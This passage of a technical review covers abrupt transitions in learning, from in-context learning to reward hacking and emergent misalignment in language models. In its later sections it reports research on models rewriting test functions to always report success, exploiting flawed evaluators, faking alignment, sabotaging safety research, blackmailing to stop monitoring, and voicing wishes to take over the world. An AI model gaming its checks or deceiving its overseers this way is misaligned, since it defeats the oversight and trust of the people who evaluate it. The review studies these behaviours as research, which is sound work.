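Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off between fit and complexity into a quantitative prediction. Besides regression, they studied classification and a task in which the network sees balls drawn from one of M urns and predicts the colour of the next. In the urn task, the memorizing predictor estimates which training urn the balls came from, while the generalizing predictor makes its prediction from the colour counts so far, with one added to each.

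Their model treats the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs. The weight on memorizing is 1/(1 + exp(−η)), where η is the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing after t training steps:

η = c t^(1−p) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_mem^b − K_gen^b)

ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated them by writing each predictor as a program, compressing the program together with any data it needs, and counting the bits. The memorizing program has to include the whole table of tasks, so K_mem grows with the size of the task pool.

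The three remaining free parameters are the scale c, which sets how fast evidence accumulates, p, which sets how much this slows during training, and b, which sets how heavily complexity counts. At the start of training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalizing predictor. The evidence term grows with t, and at η = 0 the two predictors have equal weight. Because the weight is a smooth function of η, the model describes a fast but continuous crossover. As η rises from −2 to 2, the weight on memorizing rises from 12% to 88%.

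Setting η = 0 gives the time of the switch:

t* = [ln 2 · (K_mem^b − K_gen^b) / (c ΔL)]^(1/(1−p)).

A larger pool raises the numerator and lowers ΔL, so t* grows faster than the number of tasks. With p = ½, a pool that doubles the complexity term and halves ΔL makes the switch happen 16 times later. If the two predictors become almost equally accurate on the training tasks, t* approaches infinity, so the general strategy lasts for any practical length of training.

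The step at which a network starts to deviate from ridge regression grows more slowly with M. Raventós and colleagues found that it rose only as about M^0.47 below their threshold. The two results are compatible, because a network can start to deviate long before it is halfway to memorizing.

To test the model, Wurgaft and colleagues used 72 combinations of task and network settings, each with 11 training runs that differed in the number of tasks in the pool. For each combination, they fitted the three parameters to the transformers' outputs in 80% of the conditions (pairs of pool size and training time) and held out the other 20%. They report almost perfect predictions for both fitted and held-out conditions. Across all conditions, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs for regression, its average agreement with the transformers in classification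 was 0.92, and the average rank correlation in the urn task was 0.97.

The held-out conditions came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so this mainly tests how well the model fills gaps between known results. Extrapolation worked less well. To see the switch, the researchers had to train for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512, compared with 100,000 for smaller pools, and to lower the learning rate gradually. Progress toward memorizing then slowed more than the model predicted.

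Wider networks memorized more, and the fitted b fell as width increased, which suggests that larger networks penalize complexity less. Under the model, a larger network may therefore lose a general strategy that a smaller one would keep.

### Does the general strategy last?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above their threshold a transformer only gets closer to ridge regression, however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer approached both predictors throughout training, but it approached the memorizing one faster. They expect it would eventually switch to memorizing, though perhaps only after a very long time.

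*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views, using a task with sequences from different random processes. It identifies two thresholds in task diversity. Above the lower one, the general mechanism forms before the memorizing one, because adding tasks slows memorizing but hardly affects how quickly the general mechanism forms. The upper threshold probably reflects the network's limited capacity to store and retrieve tasks. A general strategy would be temporary between the thresholds but could last above the upper one, where the network lacks the capacity to memorize the tasks.

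*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) questions whether memorizing and generalizing are competing strategies. It finds that the generalizing predictor is approximately the memorizing predictor with only the low-degree terms of its expansion kept. A network that is learning to memorize learns these terms first, so it passes close to the general solution before it has finished fitting the training tasks. On this account, the network generalizes because it is still underfitting, and the shift to memorizing does not require a barrier or crossing of free energies.

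### What the prediction needs in advance

Wurgaft and colleagues' equation does not require access to the transformer's weights, but the researchers had to write down both candidate predictors, measure their losses on the training tasks and estimate their complexity. They also needed outputs from trained transformers to fit the equation's three parameters. The equation does not apply to the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor, and so far it covers only the network's behaviour on training tasks.

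The complexity estimates also had to be adjusted in three of the classification settings, where transformers memorized small pools more readily than the compressed programs implied. The researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five to improve the fit.

The candidates are easy to list in regression and the urn task because Bayes' rule gives the best predictor for the training pool and the best one for the wider distribution. But such a list can be incomplete, even in small experiments. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer trained on a task that it could solve either by memorizing labels in its weights or by reading them from the context. In-context learning appeared and later disappeared, as in the other experiments, but the network then used an unexpected hybrid of the two strategies instead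 of pure memorization. The strategies also shared parts of their circuitry and could help each other develop, whereas the equation of Wurgaft and colleagues treats the candidates as fixed and competing.

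## Reward hacking that sets in at a threshold

**Reward hacking** occurs when a system earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success, without doing what they intended. For example, a language model learning to program might rewrite the tests that check its code instead of solving the problem. The reward used in training is called the proxy reward, and the reward that expresses the intended task is called the true reward.

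The cheese-seeking mouse lost reward when it followed its proxy goal in situations where the intended goal required different behavior, so more training could in principle correct it. A reward hack earns at least as much proxy reward as honest work, and often more, so further training tends to reinforce it. In several experiments, hacking has begun suddenly, and some researchers call the change a phase transition.

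### A solvable model with a correct reward

There is an exactly solved model of learning from rewards, though not of hacking. Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *The RL Perceptron*, adapted the teacher-student perceptron to reinforcement learning. In each episode, the student faces L random inputs xᵢ and answers each with a decision yᵢ of +1 or −1. The teacher's weights B determine the right decisions, but the student learns only whether it got all L of them right. If it did, it receives a reward r, and otherwise a penalty p. Its weights then change by

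ΔW = G/(L√N) · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where N is the number of components of each input, and G is r after a success and −p after a failure. (Both r and p include the learning rate.) A reward strengthens every decision in the episode, and a penalty weakens every one. The rule is a simplified form of REINFORCE, the method that trained the mouse.

The order parameters are the overlap R = W·B/N and the squared length Q = W·W/N. The student makes the right decision with probability P = 1 − arccos(R/√Q)/π. If t is the number of episodes divided by N, then for large N

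dR/dt = (r+p)/√(2π) · (1 + R/√Q) P^(L−1) − pR √(2/(πQ))

dQ/dt = (r+p) √(2Q/π) · (1 + R/√Q) P^(L−1) − 2p √(2Q/π) + [(r² − p²)P^L + p²]/L.

Simulations with 900 inputs agree well with these equations.

Sparse rewards delay learning. An untrained student gets each decision right half the time, so it gets all 13 decisions in an episode right about once in 8,192 episodes. If failures carry no penalty, its weights change only after those successes. Its average reward stays near zero for a long time and then rises rapidly. Each additional decision per episode halves the overlap's initial growth rate. A perceptron that learns from labels has no such plateau.

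A small penalty shortens the plateau because the student then also learns from failures, but a large one can make a poor policy stable. This is easiest to see if the student's length is fixed at Q = 1, which reduces the equations to

dR/dt = (r+p)/√(2π) · P^(L−1)(1 − R²) − R[(r² − p²)P^L + p²]/(2L).

The first term represents the pull of the weights toward the teacher, and the second represents random disturbances that turn them away. An untrained student fails almost every episode, so penalties keep disturbing its weights while giving it little information. Solving for the stable points with L = 13 and r = 1 gives three ranges.

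| Penalty p | Stable policies | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Good only | About 91% |
| 0.25 to 0.74 | Good and poor | 84–91% and 50–55% |
| Above 0.74 | Poor only | About 50% |

At a penalty of p = 0.3, a student that starts with an overlap above about 0.33 reaches the good policy, but one that starts with random weights almost always ends up with the poor one. Patel and colleagues describe the change as a first-order transition in the penalty. The two penalty thresholds also imply hysteresis. A student that has already learned the good policy keeps it until the penalty reaches 0.74, but a new student reliably finds it only below 0.25. Learning is very slow just below the lower threshold.

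The RL perceptron shows that learning from rewards can have two stable outcomes, but it does not model reward hacking. The student earns the reward only by making every decision as the teacher would, so there is nothing to exploit, and the poor policy is close to guessing. A variant that also rewards episodes with a few wrong decisions comes closest to reward hacking. The student then learns faster but ends up less accurate. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a video game, where agents that could survive several hits learned faster but ended up worse at dodging than agents with a single life.

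### A flawed reward can produce a bend without a jump

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models training on a proxy reward that differs from the true reward. It describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward is a linear function on it. If training follows the steepest increase in the proxy reward, the policy moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then continues along that face. The true reward can rise until the policy reaches the face and fall afterward.

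For example, suppose a chatbot's answers contain an amount a of accuracy and b of flattery. The proxy reward is a + b, the true reward is a − b/2, and the chatbot's limits require 2a + b ≤ 3. Starting from zero, training raises both amounts equally until a = b = 1, where the true reward is 0.5. Training then lowers accuracy and raises flattery until a = 0 and b = 3. As it does, the proxy reward rises from 2 to 3 while the true reward falls from 0.5 to −1.5. The true reward switches abruptly from rising to falling, but its value never jumps. It would jump only if training switched between separate strategies without passing through mixtures of them.

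### Larger networks that keep a car from merging

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such switches in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

In one well-known example, a network controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which can raise the average. Suppose 20 cars drive on the highway at 10 metres per second, and one more car merging would slow them all to 9 and drive at 9 itself. The average speed of the 21 cars is 9.0 if the car merges and 9.5 if it stays stopped on the ramp, although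 its passengers then never arrive.

Pan and colleagues published 23 trained policies for this task and labelled seven of them problematic because their true reward was low. Their example of an acceptable policy was a network with a single hidden layer of only four units. The proxy was particularly bad in this task because it was negatively correlated with the true reward, but hacking also occurred in tasks where the correlation was clearly positive.

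| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | Sudden fall in true reward | Fall without a jump | No fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Five of the nine settings showed no jump as networks grew. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but used so much insulin that the total cost of treatment rose.

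The researchers also varied three other aspects of capability, each in one environment. True reward fell when traffic agents could control their acceleration more finely, and fell slightly when pandemic agents received more accurate infection data. As Riverraid agents trained for longer, true reward rose at first and then fell. The four sudden falls in the table all come from varying network size.

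### Hacking that recedes and returns

Language models learning to program can use a simpler exploit. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about 3 billion) on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested this.

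Hacking came in three phases. In roughly the first 10 training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs usually failed the new tests too. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with a line that printed a success message. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

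By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of test problems when hacking was possible, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

A correct solution and a successful hack both receive a reward of 3.5, so the average reward from each depends on how often it works. A model whose code always compiles and solves 15% of problems averages 0.95. A test function that always reports success gets 3.5 every time, an advantage that the failed rewrites of the first phase did not have.

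Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, to test whether a shortage of honest reward drives the return to hacking. Each step produced 256 programs, and they lowered the limit on correct ones from 50 to 10. Lower limits made hacking return sooner in both models. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama, which solved fewer, still returned to it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which cheating began as true reward levelled off in two models and as it dropped in two others.

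Researchers can more easily measure when reward hacking starts if they plant the exploit themselves. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Expected number in a batch of 128 | Steps until half the stories contain it |
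|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |

If training multiplies the odds of using a word by e^g at every step, a word that starts in a share h of the stories reaches half of them after ln((1 − h)/h)/g steps. A growth rate g of 0.23 fits the two most common words but predicts only 23 to 28 steps for the other three. Those took longer, probably because many batches had no stories containing the word, so there was nothing to reinforce. The initial shares of the rarest words are also uncertain, since 0.16% is a single story in 640.

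Even "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of the stories by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but does not prevent it. In further runs with the word "silver", hacking began soonest, after 38 steps, when the visible task was nearly impossible. It began after 47 to 51 steps when the task was trivially easy, and after 58 to 77 when the model could gradually improve at it. Progress on the visible task thus seems to delay hacking by competing with it for influence on the weights.

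### A model of the evaluator that comes first

Some exploits require a system to work out what its evaluator fails to check. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how this ability develops in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that could be fooled in three ways. They measured the true reward with a complete set of tests that was not used in training.

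At regular intervals during training, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs. They asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and, if it was wrong but would still pass, how it would do so. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

The model's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the test's verdict at step 47, and its ability to explain the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as hacking in at least 25% of programs in two consecutive evaluations, began only at step 164, about 60 steps after the model could explain the exploit. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%.

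This understanding seems to contribute to hacking. When Beigi and colleagues removed the corresponding patterns from the network's internal activity, the share of hacks fell by 26 percentage points, while the network's accuracy on a programming test without the flawed evaluator barely changed. The intervention also increased ordinary failures, so it did not turn hacks into honest solutions.

They then compared models of three sizes. The combined score is the share of known hacks for which a model's answers to all three questions scored at least 4.

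| Parameters | Combined score | Hacked programs at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold in scale, but three model sizes cannot locate a threshold or show that one exists. The odds of hacking rose roughly as the 1.5th power of model size between the first two rows and in proportion to size between the last two, so a smooth curve fits the data. All three models had the same training budget, and the smallest may just have needed longer training.

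Understanding the evaluator does not determine how much a model hacks, either. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had the highest combined score in these comparisons, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time.

### Is it a phase transition?

A choice between two strategies can make true reward fall suddenly, without the free energy or the many interacting parts of a physical phase transition. Suppose that merging and stopping each earn a proxy reward that rises smoothly with network size, and that training always finds the strategy with the higher proxy reward. Where the two curves cross, the policy switches and the true reward drops. The proxy reward changes slope there but does not jump, because it is always the higher of the two curves.

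Pan and colleagues, however, report that the proxy reward also rose rapidly at their thresholds. This suggests that stopping would already have earned more than merging in somewhat smaller networks, but that training had not found the stopping strategy or the networks could not carry it out. To tell which, one could start a smaller network with that strategy and see whether the strategy survives training. If it did, the merging policy could be a metastable state.

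The data are also too sparse to establish a transition. Pan and colleagues' published collection has between 10 and 23 policies for each of its five tasks. They averaged each policy's reward over 5 to 32 simulated runs, but these averages do not show how much networks of the same size differ when they start from different random weights. Pan and colleagues also cannot test whether the change sharpens in larger systems, as Bi and colleagues did for grokking, because network size is already the control parameter.

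*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the best evidence on repeated runs for language models. It reports 325 training runs under 33 combinations of settings, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and defines onset as the first step at which at least half the sampled programs were hacks. Onset varied widely between runs with identical settings. In a test with eight combinations, the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 23.5% on average. A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably lead to an earlier onset.

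Deng and colleagues reproduced these onsets with a simple simulation. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and any other result. At each step it draws programs at random according to these probabilities, then uses the rewards to adjust them for all problems. Deng and colleagues fitted the adjustment rule to 10 runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset in the larger one. The average error was 11.3%, or 12.9% without one combination whose error was exactly zero, probably because hacking did not become dominant in either the real or the simulated runs.

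In the simulation, hacks that happen to occur are reinforced, which makes further hacks more likely. This feedback produces a steep rise even though the simulation has no built-in threshold. Similarly, when a committee machine escapes its plateau in online training, a small asymmetry grows exponentially. By this account, the start of hacking is a dynamical transition out of an unstable state, and its timing depends on chance events early in training.

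A first-order transition should also show hysteresis, and one experiment comes close to testing for it. At step 180, when 40% of programs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues switched from the flawed tests to the complete ones. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score for understanding the evaluator hardly changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

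The model clearly retained something from its earlier training, but this is not hysteresis in the physical sense. With hysteresis, the same reward would support either hacking or honest work for a long time, depending on the model's history. Hacking instead disappeared soon after the reward for it did, and came back when the reward returned. The earlier training affected only how quickly it came back. Part of that effect may reflect the 3% of hacks that remained, since a rare behavior can spread quickly. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a word present in 1.56% of stories spread to half of them in 18 steps.

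Hacking can also persist without any change in the weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that once three language models discovered a hack while playing a series of games, they almost always used it again. The models' earlier moves were still in their input, so this persistence is not evidence for or against stable states of training.

Reward hacking does not always take over when it is possible. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was unexpectedly hard to produce through reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry hacking over from one problem to another. Yet Wu and Tang found hack rates above 75% in two Qwen 3 models, in an environment where one exploit works on every problem. When hacking begins also depends on the kind of flaw. In *Reproducing,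 Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models began to exploit an evaluator's bias toward a certain tone or wording early in training, but began to exploit its bias toward self-praise only later.

A direct test for hysteresis would raise and then lower the reward for a hack in small steps, with long training at each value. If hacking started at a higher reward than it stopped at, and the gap remained with longer training, the two strategies would be separate stable states, like the good and poor policies of the RL perceptron. None of these experiments included this test.

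## Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a new task by **fine-tuning** it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained security holes but did not warn about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and expressed a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this spread from narrow bad training to broadly harmful behaviour **emergent misalignment**.

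### Rates and controls

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suspect that selecting the eight questions inflated the 20% figure.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a security course, mostly did not either. The effect therefore depends both on the insecure code and on whether the assistant is harming an unsuspecting user.

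In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI repeated the experiment with questions from eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. Results were similar for a version without safety training. A reasoning model also became misaligned when it saw no bad examples and was only rewarded for giving wrong answers. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on something the model already represents.

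Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12, but the test included questions about harm and safety, which are directly related to that training data.

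### A turn during training

Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the simplest setting that shows the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, they studied models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with 14 billion they got 40% misaligned answers while 99% of answers remained coherent. They also reduced the trainable part of the model to a rank-1 adapter. This leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product of two vectors to it:

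W′ = W + s b aᵀ

The adapter measures how strongly the input points along a and adds a corresponding amount of b, scaled by s, to the output. Everything the model learns in fine-tuning is stored in a and b.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner and colleagues looked for a sudden change in these vectors. They subtracted a vector's value at a given step from its values five steps earlier and five steps later, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A straight path gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) reports that the model learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of steps.

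In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data and added directions linked to a reckless speaker to its internal activity. The share of misaligned answers rose gradually as the added directions were strengthened, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no such effect. A model can therefore learn a direction quickly even if that direction has only a weak effect on its answers.

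Rao and colleagues could not confirm that the turn predicts misalignment. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first round, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers, and later rounds showed many peaks whichever way the behaviour was moving. (The misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from a larger adapter, which weakens it.)

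Their experiment also showed apparent hysteresis, but it disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. In the original run, about 40 safe examples realigned the model, and a second round of training on risky advice did not misalign it again. The safe answers in that run were much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths matched, the second round made the model misaligned again.

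Schreiber and Goldstein instead tested behaviour at regular intervals during fine-tuning on insecure code.

| Model | Last checkpoint without detectable misalignment, out of 40 steps | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
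| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87% |

In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping most of what they had learned. The delay is partly due to the test, which can miss a small early change. It also depends on the data. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of the task had been learned.

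### Order parameters in plain English

Most of the earlier models came with an order parameter, such as the overlap with a known teacher. For a language model's behaviour, researchers have to choose one. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch, 2025) proposes a way to do this. It builds on *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for detecting rapid change without an order parameter.

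The method starts by sampling answers to the same prompts from successive checkpoints. For each point in training, it compares the distribution of answers just before, P₁, with the distribution just after, P₂. One distance that Arnold and colleagues use is

D = ½ Σ (P₁(x) − P₂(x))² / (P₁(x) + P₂(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. For example, if a model has only a harmless and a harmful answer to choose from, and the share of harmful ones rises from 0 to 20%, D is 0.11. A peak in D marks a rapid change.

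A peak does not show what has changed, however. When Arnold and colleagues gave Pythia models a bare number as a prompt, the output changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because the models encode the larger numbers differently. Arnold and Lörch therefore describe possible order parameters in plain English, such as how well an answer agrees with human values or how wordy it is. They have another language model score every answer on each description, then measure how far the distribution of scores shifts.

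Since the scores are calculated from the answers, their distribution cannot shift by more than the distribution of the answers. Dividing the distance D for the scores by D for the full answers gives the share of the total change that this description captures. If D is 0.50 for the full answers and 0.015 for the alignment scores, alignment captures 3% of the change. The shares of different descriptions can overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.

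Schreiber and Goldstein report that changes in alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in Arnold and Lörch's experiments, and that alignment deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. Such a small share can still matter a great deal, because a model may rephrase thousands of harmless answers while a few others become dangerous.

Arnold and Lörch also found that the model's behaviour changes after the gradient norm peaks. The gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, and its peak can look like the moment of transition. Truong describes the shift in behaviour as coming well after the peak.

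One possible reason is that behaviour depends on how far the weights have moved rather than on the current size of the gradient. Steady progress can then go almost unnoticed, as on the committee machine's plateau. For example, if the log-odds of a harmful answer rise steadily from −7 to 0, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.1% to 50%, but is only 3% at the halfway point.

Nadaf looked for such early movement by measuring the probability the model assigned to misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code already moved this measure towards misalignment, about 7% more than the first step on the educational version. The size of the first movement on each question predicted later movement, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But the first step did not show whether a dataset was dangerous, because ordinary chat data pushed the measure in the same direction,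 and the model trained on educational code ended up giving at least as many misaligned answers as the one trained on insecure code.

Arnold and colleagues call any sudden qualitative shift a phase transition, but none of these fine-tuning experiments tested whether the change sharpens in larger systems.

### Misalignment that follows reward hacking

Few developers would deliberately train on insecure code, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in programming environments that resembled production ones but had exploitable flaws. The models that learned to exploit these flaws also pretended to share their trainers' goals, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful aims.

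In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at possible hacks. They then gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for a violation. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The timing of the broader misalignment is therefore as uncertain as the timing of reward hacking.

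Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, largely removed the effect. The model hacked just as much but was about as well aligned as models that had not learned to hack. This matches Betley and colleagues' educational control, in which the same code had a different meaning because the user had asked for it. But an independent replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

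Jose and Stastny also tried to change the meaning of reward hacking in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented it as a service to developers. The model then produced favorable descriptions of reward hacking, but after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55) than those of models without this training (0.25 to 0.36).

Reward hacking does not always have such broad effects. Wang and colleagues tested a reasoning model that hacked about 80% of the time, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. But it deceived users and undermined oversight more often than a model trained with a stricter grader.

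### What clean data changes

If bad examples cause misalignment, adding good ones should reduce it. In datasets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. These apparent thresholds depend on how one tests the model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When told to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with only 20% insecure code, and 25% of the time with 90%. On some questions, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share of insecure code, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They also found that GPT-4.1 trained on the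 educational code became misaligned when the test prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so the original control was not as harmless as it had seemed.

Clean data can strengthen emergent misalignment. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking under an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When clean examples with a normal prompt replaced 80% of the hacks, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%.

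Clarke and colleagues explain this with a linear regression that has two inputs, one for the task and one for the trigger (here, the inoculation prompt). In the bad examples, task and trigger always occur together, so the data cannot show which of them goes with the bad behaviour. A penalty on large weights favours the task. Clean examples contain the task without the bad behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that the trigger then brings out is

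L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean task resembles the bad one, and a and c set the strength of the penalty on the task and the trigger.

One experiment illustrates the formula. Its bad examples are number lists written by a model instructed to answer in German, and its trigger is the name Michael. With 5,000 such lists, a = 50, c = 1,500 and q = 1, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean lists. The measured shares of German answers were 0% and 72%. The formula gives a smooth rise in L rather than a jump. It came after the experiments, and its constants are illustrative. It explains how a bad trait becomes attached to a trigger, but assumes that the training data convey the trait.

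### A new objective or an existing persona

Fine-tuning on harmful advice might give the model a new objective, such as harming people, which guides its answers in every field. Alternatively, it might select a persona the model could already imitate. Pretraining on human writing exposes a model to many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to give harmful advice, so imitating such a character more lowers the training loss. The model then behaves like that character in other fields too.

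A Bayesian calculation shows how such a selection could be abrupt. Suppose the malicious character starts with odds of one to a million, and each training example is twice as likely under it as under the helpful one. After 20 examples the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one. Nobody has measured these quantities in a language model, and gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule.

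The strongest evidence for the persona reading comes from the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, on activity recorded while GPT-4o processed pretraining text. One feature, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which their tests did not yet detect misalignment.

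*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to these features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

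Nadaf tested whether emergent misalignment requires the existing structure. Blocking the directions linked to a reckless speaker throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the result does not show that the narrow behaviour can be learned without the broader misalignment. The directions came from a single model that had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment does not show how they originated.

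The spread of a behaviour also depends on how closely the training context resembles the model's usual persona. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained a model to respond under a special prompt as it would by default, then taught it to hack rewards under that prompt. In one case, a measure of how far hacking stayed confined to the training context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

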